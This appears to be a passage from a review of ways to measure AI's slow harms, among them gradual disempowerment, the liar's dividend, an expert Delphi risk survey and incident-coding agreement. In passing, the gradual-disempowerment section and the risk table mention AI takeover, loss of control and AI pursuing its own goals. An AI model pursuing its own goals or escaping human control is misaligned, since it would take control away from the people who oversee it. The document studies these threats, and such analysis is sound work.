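Perlman's objection is a good argument against the phrase "death sentence", but it doesn't refute the mechanisms. A court could use AI to clear a two-year backlog and still end up with fewer judges who can reason through a hard case, and someone would have to measure both. The argument is also sweeping, while its proposed remedies are modest and incremental. Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) discuss why in *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?*, an interview for the legal site Lawfare, and consider AI tools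 built for a particular institution. If such a tool could preserve expertise and accountability, the damage would come from how institutions adopt AI and would be avoidable.

### Gradual disempowerment

Hartzog and Silbey fear that institutions will stop working. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the related argument that institutions might work very efficiently, but no longer for the benefit of people. They start by observing that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well, and ask why.

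One reason is that people steer these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. Another is that the systems run on human work and thought, so they can't neglect people for long. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers to obey its orders and officials to apply its laws, and any of them can refuse. If AI did this work, elections could continue, but the government would lose a strong reason to keep its citizens content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live off oil or other resources and depend much less on taxing their people.

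They expect the problem to spread from one part of society to another. A company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying, and the laws it obtains can make it richer still. AI systems would also pursue existing incentives more effectively, including those that already harm people. Eventually people might be unable to influence what happens to them, even if no AI system ever seizes power.

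Sharma and colleagues connect this to the individual disempowerment they looked for in chat logs. They argue that before AI systems compete with people directly, people who work with AI will compete with people who don't. If those who work with AI win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less well, the economy could drift away from those values while people still hold the jobs.

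This argument is about whether institutions deserve trust, not whether people will trust them. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies could pay generous benefits and be popular for decades while its citizens lost any practical means of changing it, and a survey of public confidence would not detect that loss.

The main objection is that somebody would still own everything. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, argues that if wages disappeared, income would go to the owners of capital, who are human, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. Most people might lose their influence, but a small group would gain enormously, which is better described as concentration of power. For everyone to lose control, including the leaders of the United States, China and the AI companies, the AI systems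 would probably have to be misaligned, since those leaders could ask aligned systems for honest warnings. The notes include a guess, made after a couple of days with the paper it discusses, that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

The objection matters for deciding which threat to work on, but it matters less to the benefits claimant, who has equally little say over the state whether a few hundred people control it or nobody does.

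The same notes suggest that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. In a LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the paper's authors argues against waiting because the process may make a sudden AI takeover more likely, much as a race between developers would. Dependence on AI could also remove the means of responding. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organisation that keeps the legal right to switch off its AI system but has lost the people and procedures it would need to carry on without it. The paper's test is whether delegation "remains reversible in practice", which an evaluator could check. For example, a benefits office could process a week of claims by hand each year and count how many it got wrong.

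Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out political conflict, organised opposition and changes of public mood. Hartzog and Silbey give an example of resistance in a footnote. Commercial legal databases once offered universities cheap access on condition that law schools trained students to use their products, and universities responded by building free public databases of the law. Jedlička is probably right that a steady, unopposed loss of influence is unlikely. But people can resist such a loss only if they notice it while they still have some influence to use.

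### The liar's dividend

Experiments can test the narrower claim that fakes make it easier to deny the truth. Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend in 2019. A politician caught on a recording can say it is fake, and people are more likely to believe the denial if they think fakes are common.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats this as a problem of inference. Suppose a voter believes that a share *p* of political recordings is fake, and a platform's detector catches a share *s* of the fakes and wrongly flags a share *f* of the genuine ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a recording is fake even though it has passed the detector is:

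*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The liar's dividend here is the chance that a recording is fake even though it passed a detector. If the detector catches 80% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings, a voter who thinks one recording in ten is fake should think a recording that passes has a 2% chance of being fake. A voter who thinks half are fake should put the chance at 17%. The second voter is more suspicious of genuine recordings, but has made no error of reasoning if half of recordings really are fake. In this model, the liar's dividend may reflect a worse environment rather than worse reasoning, although it is often described as epistemic degradation.

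Real voters may not reason like this, so Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested the effect directly in *The Liar's Dividend*. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read or watched a report of one of four real scandals in which a politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician dismissed the report as misinformation, either by stressing how hard it is to know what is true or by blaming political opponents.

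When the scandal was reported in text, politicians gained support by falsely claiming that the story was misinformation. Support rose by an average of 0.17 standard deviations when the claim stressed uncertainty and 0.21 when it blamed opponents. In the first experiment, 44% of people opposed a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% for one who claimed misinformation. Opposition fell even among supporters of the other party. The false claims also worked better than an apology and at least as well as a simple denial.

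When Schiff and colleagues showed people the scandal on video, the false claims mostly failed, with a significant gain in only one of four tests. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found a large effect for video in early 2024. They showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, genuine footage of an American politician slurring a speech. Participants who then read that the video was a deepfake rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read an apology. People may have become more willing to doubt video since 2022, but the studies also made different comparisons. Schiff and colleagues compared most of their claims with silence, whereas an apology confirms that the politician was drunk, so some of the gap reflects the damage done by confessing.

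Neither team found that a false claim lowered trust in the media. Grohmann and colleagues' result means little because their sample was too small to detect a modest drop. Schiff and colleagues' result is stronger, but it concerns one statement about one scandal, read by people who had been hearing about fake news for years. It doesn't show the effect of many such statements. Their text experiments are also not really about AI, because politicians could call newspaper reports false long before language models existed.

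### When institutions say they use AI

Other experiments measure how trust changes when a professional or a public body discloses that it uses AI. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 for *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025) and consistently found that people had less trust in those who disclosed their AI use than in those who said nothing. For example, students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Trust fell even further when someone else revealed the AI use.

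For *Or They Could Just Not Use It?* (2024), Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon showed nearly 1,500 Americans news articles with or without a label saying that AI had generated them. The label lowered trust in the publisher by about half a point on an 11-point scale, although readers didn't find the labeled articles less accurate or more biased. Listing each article's sources largely removed the effect.

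Public bodies also seem to benefit from giving reasons and hearings. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022) that people considered an AI judge less fair than a human one, but the gap narrowed if the parties got a hearing and the decision was easier to interpret. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), by Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, tested reactions to a refused visa and to a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision raised trust more than making the algorithm available for inspection, though the results differed between the two cases.

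These experiments support Hartzog and Silbey's view that people want reasons from institutions. They count against the view that AI necessarily destroys legitimacy, because fairly simple changes restored some of the legitimacy lost when AI was used. All of them measure first reactions, mostly to hypothetical cases in which participants had no stake. A claimant who has waited six months for a decision might care more about speed than these participants did, or be much angrier.

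Newspapers also have an incentive not to disclose their use of AI, because one that labels its AI articles honestly will tend to be trusted less than one that doesn't, at least until someone finds out. An evaluator who treated any fall in trust as harm would penalize the honest newspaper.

### Polls over several decades

It is hard to tell from opinion polls whether AI is eroding trust on a large scale, because trust in many institutions fell long before AI could have had much effect on it. In 1964, 77% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time, according to figures compiled by the Pew Research Center. By 1980, after the Vietnam War, Watergate and years of inflation, only about a quarter did.

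Polls don't show a new collapse in institutional trust since chatbots arrived. Gallup asks Americans every year how much confidence they have in institutions including the courts, the press and the schools. The average share with "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence fell from 48% in 1979 to 27% in mid-2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and was 28% in 2025.

That isn't evidence that AI is harmless. Confidence might have recovered without AI, and an average can hide movements in opposite directions. In 2025, for example, Republicans' confidence rose and Democrats' fell after the presidency changed hands, a swing large enough to hide any modest effect of AI. A single figure for institutional trust would also miss differences between institutions. In *A Crisis of Political Trust?* (2025), Viktor Valgarðsson and colleagues compared surveys from many countries between 1958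 and 2019 and found that trust in parliaments and governments had declined across democracies, while trust in the police, the civil service and the legal system had held up better.

Researchers could learn more by comparing similar institutions that adopt AI at different times. If one region's benefits office starts using AI in March and its neighbour's starts a year later, the difference in public trust between the two offices during that year would be some evidence of AI's effect. The comparison would still be imperfect, since an office may adopt AI because its service is already failing, and people in both regions read the same national news.

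### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, and trustworthiness is a property of the person or institution being trusted. An institution is trustworthy if it is competent, honest and reliable at the things people depend on it for. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that the aim should be well-placed trust, because more trust in people who don't deserve it is no improvement. The liar's dividend is an example of misplaced trust, since a politician gains support by lying.

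The table applies the distinction to a benefits office that starts using AI.

| The office's decisions | Public confidence falls | Public confidence holds |
|---|---|---|
| As reliable as before | The harm is unwarranted distrust, and people stop claiming money they are due | No harm of this kind |
| Less reliable | The harm is the bad decisions, and distrust is a correct response | The harm is the bad decisions, and misplaced trust helps them continue |

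A category called "erosion of institutional trust" covers loss of trust whether or not the institution has got worse, but it misses cases where an institution gets worse and people still trust it. Those cases may be the most dangerous, because nobody complains. The families in the Dutch childcare benefit case had good reason to distrust the tax authority that wrongly accused them. Filing that case only under lost trust would record the families' reasonable reaction but omit what the authority did to them.

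A taxonomy could avoid this by having one category for institutions that become less reliable and another for distrust that their conduct doesn't justify. Justified distrust can still have bad consequences, for example if a wrongly accused family never again applies for help. Those consequences belong in the first category because the institution's failure caused them.

To separate the categories, an evaluator would need both a survey and evidence about the institution, such as how many of its decisions are overturned on appeal, how quickly it corrects mistakes and whether it gives reasons. Benefits offices produce this kind of evidence, but people find it much harder to agree on whether a newspaper or a university has become less reliable, and their answers often follow their politics.

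The two can also affect each other. Jedlička recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank whose customers wrongly believe that it is about to fail. They all withdraw their money, and it fails. Something similar could happen more slowly at the benefits office. If claimants who have heard wrong answers from a chatbot stop applying and appealing, the office loses the appeals that would have exposed its errors, and its decisions get worse. After two years the office might deserve distrust that it didn't deserve at the start, so a coder would need to know whether the distrust or the worse decisions came first.

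## Expert ratings of likelihood and severity

Polls and experiments haven't established how serious the slow harms are, but companies and regulators still have to decide which risks to work on first. They can ask experts for estimates. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, see how the others answered, and can revise their ratings in the next round. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague, and reading each other's reasons can clear up disagreements that come from misreading a question.

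In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used this method to compare the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. The team, from MIT and the University of Queensland, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about. 127 claimed expertise in loss of human agency, but only 34 in environmental harm.

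For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The team deliberately kept this second description short, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

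The levels cover ten kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, and damage to democratic norms and privacy. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that worked on the study, experts were supposed to use the highest level that applied if a risk could cause several kinds of harm. Harm counts as catastrophic if it involves more than 1 million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or something the team considered comparable, such as "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in".

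### How the risks compare

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

Three of the risks in the table largely overlap with those named in the EU's Code of Practice, and the other three aren't named in the Code. The percentages are the average chance of catastrophic harm.

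| Risk | Named in the EU Code | Average severity, 1 to 5 | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Largely | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Largely | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Largely, as loss of control | 3.44 or lower | About 17% | 9% |
| Power centralisation | No | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Governance failure | No | 3.44 or lower | About 14% | 5% to 10% |
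| False information | No | 3.44 | 12.8% | 7% |

The 7% figure for false information comes from *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, an account of the study in the trade publication PPC Land.

Experts rated power centralisation about as severe as weapons and cyberattacks, and the uncertainty ranges for catastrophic harm overlap heavily (12% to 25% and 15% to 28%, respectively). Companies test models for help with weapons and hacking before release, but no comparable test exists for power centralisation. Testing the model might be the wrong approach anyway, since the harm depends mostly on who owns the technology. Saeri and colleagues think competition policy and labour protections would do more to address such risks than a developer's safety team could.

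The team's written results give only limits on the ratings for loss of human agency (people handing decisions to AI) and loss of consensus reality (the subdomain closest to epistemic degradation). Charts in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View* show the full ratings. Neither risk was among the five most severe, so each had an average severity rating of 3.44 or lower. On average, specialists gave each risk a 5% to 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. Even 5% is a high chance of catastrophe. Nobody rated erosion of institutional trust, because the Repository has no subdomain for it.

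These percentages are averages of personal judgments, and experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe. If one expert in five put that chance at 50% and the rest put it at zero, the average would be 10%, even though no expert chose that figure. Adding up the ratings also wouldn't give the chance of at least one catastrophe, since one disaster could fall under several categories.

### What the average severity hides

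The average severity in the table is what MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a chart with a short explanation, calls expected severity. Each level has a number from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). If *p*₁ to *p*₅ are the probabilities of the five levels, then:

Expected severity = 1*p*₁ + 2*p*₂ + 3*p*₃ + 4*p*₄ + 5*p*₅

In MIT FutureTech's example, the probabilities of severity levels 1 to 5 are 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%. The expected severity is therefore 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25, or 2.55. But a very different risk can have the same expected severity.

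| | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Expected severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT FutureTech's example | 20% | 30% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 2.55 |
| A risk with a fatter tail | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 25% | 2.55 |

The risk with the fatter tail is five times as likely to be catastrophic, but it is also more likely to be negligible, and the two differences cancel out. The chart's other measure, the chance of substantial or worse harm, is 50% for MIT FutureTech's example and 40% for the risk with the fatter tail, so readers would probably judge the more dangerous risk to be slightly safer.

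This happens because the formula treats the steps between levels as equal. On the study's financial scale, each level's minimum loss is at least 100 times that of the level below. If every outcome costs the minimum for its level, the expected loss is about $5 billion in MIT FutureTech's example and $25 billion for the risk with the fatter tail.

The actual results show the same problem. The five most severe risks have almost identical averages, from 3.44 to 3.49, but their chances of catastrophic harm range from 12.8% to 21.5%. A company that looked only at the averages would conclude that false information and dangerous capabilities were about equally urgent. That might be reasonable for a company that cares mostly about common, moderate harms, but it should make that choice knowingly.

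### Deaths and dollars on one scale

The threshold for catastrophe equates 1 million deaths with a loss of $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. US government agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million when they assess regulations. At that rate, $100 billion is equivalent to fewer than 10,000 deaths. A 10% chance of catastrophe could therefore mean a 10% chance of a large economic loss with no deaths.

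Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that small changes to them could move some risks above or below 10%. They originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot with six experts, because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The change left a gap in the scale, where severe losses end at $10 billion and catastrophic ones start at $100 billion, so an expert who expected a $50 billion loss had no correct answer to choose.

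Some of the sharpest criticism comes from the panellists' own comments, which the team published anonymously. One called the question about inequality and unemployment "severely flawed". If a million software engineers who each earned $100,000 were out of work for a year, their lost wages would reach the threshold for catastrophe, even if society as a whole was flourishing. Others read the threshold of $100 billion over five years as $20 billion a year, and one of them wrote that financial scams using AI already cost more than that. On this reading, a rating for fraud partly describes harm that is already happening.

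Another panellist asked whether harm meant the total damage or the difference from a world without AI. The example was a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who are then less likely to get a transplant. If the realistic alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance doesn't cover, it is unclear how many of the resulting deaths to attribute to the formula. The survey didn't specify which meaning to use, so two experts who agreed on the facts could give very different ratings.

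The survey covered harm over five years and didn't require a single event, but Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a catastrophic outcome as "an event" with more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Diffuse harms could reach the survey's threshold by accumulating, but they would never meet a single-event definition like the one in California's SB 53.

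### Who took part

To qualify, experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. The team invited people directly, asked participants to nominate colleagues, and let people nominate themselves. Of 826 people invited directly or through colleagues, 163 (20%) took part. People who worry about AI are probably more likely to enter the field and to accept such an invitation.

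Among the experts who gave details, 79% were from North America or Europe, 68% were men, and 45% worked at universities. Only nine people worked at leading AI companies and 12 in government. The panel is therefore better placed to judge published research than what companies know internally. It also had no separate group for people affected by AI, such as benefits claimants, although it rated AI users and the public as the most vulnerable.

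The panellists are specialists in AI risk and may not have a record of accurate forecasting. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a strong forecasting record do. In earlier forecasting tournaments, estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, but those tournaments used much stricter definitions of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues say their results are within an order of magnitude of estimates on forecasting platforms. That isn't very reassuring, because an estimate of 18% would meet this standard even if the true figure were 2%.

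The study's summary page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says most established risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The paper cites American dam guidelines, for example. Engineers can base estimates for a dam on inspections, flood records and past failures, but the experts had no comparable record for most AI risks. The experts' estimates are a good reason to investigate a risk further, but a regulator would need more evidence before treating them like the measured risk of a dam collapsing.

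### Judging slow harms

The study's ten kinds of harm do not include loss of agency or psychological harm. The scale draws on the CSET AI Harm Framework, whose developers also had trouble recording intangible harms consistently. One claimant's €900 loss would count as negligible. If 100 claimants a year lost the same amount for five years, the total of €450,000 would count as minor. But the harm to the claimant who gradually stops making decisions has no obvious place on the scale, however many people it affects.

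Experts who rated loss of agency therefore had to rate it in terms of other harms. One pointed to suicides linked to daily reliance on AI assistants and gave severe harm a 10% chance under business as usual. Another started from financial losses of more than $10,000, then gave catastrophe a 10% chance because society might gradually lose control or become locked into particular values. Both arguments are reasonable, but they concern different harms, so averaging their ratings doesn't measure lost agency.

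The scale includes epistemic harm under "toxic or malicious content", where the catastrophic level includes a "global breakdown of truth and trust". A tenants' group that stops checking official guidance is far less severe than that. One panellist who rated loss of consensus reality cited the damage from the war in Ukraine, trade wars and disagreements during the COVID-19 pandemic, but did not estimate how much of it came from AI. Published comments like these show how some experts reasoned, but they can't be used to estimate how common that reasoning was.

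The five-year limit also means that the ratings understate slow harms. One panellist expected loss of agency to be neglected until 2030, but thought the best chances to prevent the worst outcomes might come before then. A rating of harm before 2030 leaves out the later effects of missing those chances. If people lose the habit of making decisions by 2029 and suffer the consequences in the 2030s, most of the harm falls outside the study's time frame.

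In a separate question with no severity scale, all the experts could choose up to three risks that concerned them most, and the ranking was different. Loss of consensus reality tied with dangerous capabilities for fourth place, each chosen by 21.6%. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked 20th by severity. PPC Land suggests that the experts gave slow harms more weight than was allowed by a scale built mainly around deaths and financial losses. This is plausible, but the groups of raters also differed, because only self-declared specialists rated each risk's severity. Saeri and colleagues add that some risks may have come to mind more easily.

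Experts also had little direct evidence about agency. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of research by Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts, treats human autonomy as a separate area of risk. It reports early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias, or trusting a system's output without enough scrutiny. In one study it cites, doctors' rate of detecting precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without AI fell by about six percentage points after they had worked with AI for several months. The study was observational, so other changes in the clinics may explain the drop.

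Bengio and colleagues find mixed results on AI companions, similar to those of the trials described earlier. Little research shows whether any of these changes last, or whether weaker skills in one task lead to worse decisions elsewhere in life. The Delphi panel's estimates for loss of agency therefore depend on an unmeasured link between small changes in individual users and catastrophic harm across a society.

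## Whether coders agree and categories measure what they name

Expert ratings, incident counts and rates from chat logs all depend on someone deciding which cases belong in a category such as loss of agency. Researchers can check a taxonomy's reliability (whether different coders give the same case the same label), coverage (whether real cases fit its categories) and construct validity (whether each category measures the harm it names).

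Coders can agree on how to apply a taxonomy that is uninformative. If its only category were "something bad happened", coders would almost always agree and every case would fit, but the label would not distinguish one harm from another. Finer categories are more informative but give coders more to disagree about.

### Correcting for chance

Suppose two coders read the same 100 incident reports and decide whether each incident involved epistemic harm. Both say yes to 5 incidents and both say no to 85. Each coder also says yes to 5 incidents that the other rejects. Their raw agreement is therefore 90%.

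Some of this agreement would happen by luck, since each coder says no 90% of the time. Statisticians correct for luck with a formula of this kind:

Corrected agreement = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A result of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Cohen's kappa, the most common version, calculates *P*ₑ from how often each coder used each label. Two coders who said yes at random 10% of the time would both say yes to 1% of the incidents (0.1 × 0.1) and both say no to 81% (0.9 × 0.9). *P*ₑ is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

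Gwet's AC1 is based on the assumptions that coders guess only when they can't classify a case and that a lopsided split between the labels is a sign that they seldom guess. With two labels, *P*ₑ is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of yes answers. Here that is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or about 0.88.

The same labels therefore get a mediocre score on kappa and an excellent one on AC1. The gap comes from the 85 shared "no" labels, most of which kappa treats as chance agreement and AC1 treats as real agreement. The gap disappears when both labels are equally common. The table compares the worked case with two others that have the same raw agreement.

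| Case | Both say yes | Both say no | Only one says yes | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare harm | 5 | 85 | 10 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Common harm | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Rare harm, and one coder never says yes | 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% | 0 | 0.89 |

In the last case the coders agreed on no examples of epistemic harm, yet AC1 is slightly higher than in the first. AC1 is therefore a poor guide to whether coders can recognise a rare harm, which is usually what matters with slow harms. Kappa, however, is unstable when there are few positive cases. If the coders in the first case had both said yes to 7 incidents instead of 5, and each had said yes to 3 others that the other coder did not, kappa would have been 0.67.

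In the first case, at least one coder said yes to 15 incidents, and both said yes to 5 of them, or a third. This simpler figure is probably more useful than either statistic to someone deciding whether to trust a count of epistemic harms.

### How well people agree

In the Reddit study, Rowe and colleagues had two researchers check a language model's answers about who had been harmed in each of 14 posts. The researchers agreed on 12 of the answers, and AC1 was 0.84, but kappa was exactly zero because one researcher had marked every answer correct.

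The two researchers also reviewed the harm categories the model had given to 60 posts, recording whether all, some or none of each post's labels were correct. They agreed on 71.7% of the posts, with an AC1 of 0.645 and a kappa of 0.31. After discussing their differences, they judged 89.2% of the labels correct. Rowe and colleagues attributed the modest agreement to vague posts and harms with blurred boundaries.

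That explanation is fair, but the test was also easy. The researchers marked the model's answers instead of labelling the posts themselves, and accepting a plausible label is easier than coming up with the same one independently. The 89.2% also leaves out harms the model missed. If a tenant had written about no longer checking official guidance and the model had labelled the post only as a factual error, the researchers could have marked that label correct.

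The filter that selected posts about AI harm has a similar problem. The researchers checked 50 posts it had accepted and 50 it had rejected. Of the accepted posts, 70% were about AI harm, and the filter found 97% of the harm posts in the sample, missing one. But in the full collection it rejected about nine posts for every one it accepted. If 1 in 50 of those rejected posts was about AI harm, as in the sample, the filter missed roughly 100,000 and found closer to 80% of the total. One missed post is too little evidence for a firm estimate, but the 97% clearly depends on the sample's even split between accepted and rejected posts.

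For the incidents involving children, two coders labelled 150 cases independently before discussing them, which is a stricter test. Jiao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, and found 0.73 for categories of harm and 0.67 for types of failure. By Krippendorff's convention, values from 0.67 to 0.80 support only tentative conclusions, and firm ones require values above 0.80. Kappa was 0.58 for flags marking cases where a report didn't establish that harm had fully occurred.

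The coders had most trouble separating breaches of social norms from breaches of regulation, and improper use from malicious use. Both failures in each pair belong to the same broad family, so confusing them wouldn't change the finding that problems with deployment and misuse outnumber technical faults. But it does cast doubt on the counts for individual failures, including the most common one, violation of contextual norms.

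Coders may also agree less about harm than about other facts of a case. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) describes a taxonomy for attacks on AI systems, developed with experts from industry, government and research. Three of the authors used it to tag five incidents. Their average agreement was 0.71 on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tags that coders share by the number of different tags they use. The index doesn't correct for chance, so this result is not comparable with an alpha or kappa of 0.71.

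The coders disagreed most on the fields for classifying harm. Bieringer and colleagues point out that two of the three coders had much less background in that area and conclude that coders need guidelines. Training would probably help, but these coders had helped write the taxonomy, and people new to it might agree less.

Guidelines seem to improve agreement between coders only up to a point. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) draws on seven years of experience with that database. When coders applied the CSET harm taxonomy to its cases, better definitions, examples and procedures reduced the variation between them but didn't remove it, partly because coders bring their own cultural and personal experience. With intangible harms, coders also often can't know whether harm occurred or only might have.

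Another taxonomy in the database classifies the technical causes of failures and has coders record their uncertainty. They mark each cause as known or potential, copy the passage they relied on and give their reasons. Coders may still disagree, but a later reader can see whether they disagreed about the facts or the definition.

Pushing for agreement can also make a category a poorer measure of the harm it names. A rule to record epistemic harm only when a report quotes a false statement would be easy to apply consistently. Under that rule, coders would record the wrong savings limit in the tenants' group chat but not that the tenants had lost the habit of checking.

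### Language models as coders

A language model can label thousands of cases cheaply, and MIT uses one for its AI Incident Tracker. MIT describes the model's agreement with expert consensus as "comparable to the agreement between 2 independent human experts", but gives no figure and says that an article is forthcoming. Without a figure, the comparison is hard to interpret, because matching two experts is a high standard for deaths and possibly a very low one for epistemic harm. It is also generally easier to agree with a consensus than with a single expert, because a consensus smooths out individual mistakes.

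In a related project with two co-authors from MIT, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) checked how well a model could pick out incidents in which vehicles had injured people. The average kappa between the model and a human was 0.69, compared with 0.56 between two humans. The paper calls this a sanity check, which is about right, because an injury in a crash is one of the easiest harms for an outsider to verify. The result is therefore little evidence of how the model would classify the case of a claimant who has stopped making decisions.

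Their main case study shows how much can depend on a few classifications. They asked how many conversations in the United States involved a chatbot encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, and used a model to search the AI Incident Database. The model found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide, and estimated two cases of harm. For 2025 it found 12 entries and estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

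Six of the 12 entries concerned individual people. Three reported safety tests in which researchers had prompted bad answers, and three were composite reports, including one based on an OpenAI statement about user numbers. The composite reports must account for nearly all of the increase. Two coders could agree that all 12 entries matched and still produce very different totals, depending on how they converted a company's statement into a number of conversations.

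Other evidence on models as coders is less favourable. When Bieringer and colleagues used ChatGPT to code reports from the AI Incident Database, its agreement with human coders was about 0.55, well below the 0.71 among the humans. They recommend using language models only to support human coders. They tested one product at one point in time, so a newer model might do better.

Some researchers treat agreement among several models as a reason for confidence in a classification. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) tests a ranking of security risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses. Three models classified 6,639 incidents independently, and cases on which all three agreed received the highest confidence. Disagreement among the models is useful for finding ambiguous cases. But models trained on much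 of the same text may share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three people with different backgrounds.

The kind of text also mattered. Most of the incidents came from technical security notices, but 342 came from AIAAIC's summaries of news reports on problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. The analysis treats its counts for these wider harms as less reliable than its counts for security flaws. The main public incident databases also rely heavily on news reports, so the same caution applies to counts based on them.

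Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the model's ratings of the Claude conversations fell within one level of a human's. Agreement within one level is a lenient standard on a scale with only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). Two people who chose levels at random would be within one level of each other 62.5% of the time. A coder who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

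The standard also counts it as a success when the model rates a mild conversation as moderate, or the reverse, although that boundary determines the study's combined rates for moderate and severe cases. If the model tended to rate mild conversations as moderate, those rates could be much too high without affecting the 95%. The smaller model that screened conversations first introduced an error in the other direction. It kept almost 90% of those with a moderate or severe rating of any kind, so the published rates may be about a tenth too low for that reason alone.

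### Categories with few cases

A taxonomy can include a harm category that coders rarely use. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) gives counts for a version of the MIT Tracker's data with 1,498 incidents. The malicious actors domain has 567 of them, while the human-computer interaction domain, which contains overreliance and loss of agency, has 42, or just under 3%.

A category may be almost empty because the harm is rare, the sources do not report it, coders do not recognise it, or coders assign its cases to a neighbouring category. In the codebook for incidents involving children, "emotional distress" has 36 cases and "anxiety / distress" has none, so the second label is probably redundant. The label for eroded trust in public information is more likely to be unused because of the sources, since a news story about one child seldom discusses what the public believes.

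Limiting the number of labels per incident has a similar effect. Jiao and colleagues allowed one code for harm to the child and one for wider harm, so any further harm in the same incident wasn't counted. In another 112 of the 1,331 incidents, the reports had too little detail to support any code for harm to the child, so more categories wouldn't have helped.

Whether a gap matters depends on what the taxonomy is for. The OWASP analysis classifies a biased hiring tool as "out of scope" and counts this as correct, because the tool's bias isn't a security flaw in a language model. A company could reasonably use such a list for security testing, but even if every security incident fit a category, the company couldn't conclude that it had covered its product's harms.

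Coverage also depends on what counts as one case. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, which a database could record as one incident or as thousands, with a separate entry for each family. Two databases could therefore classify the harm identically while their incident counts differ by a factor of thousands. It is also unclear when the faulty system came into use, and the harm has no obvious end date, since some children went into foster care.

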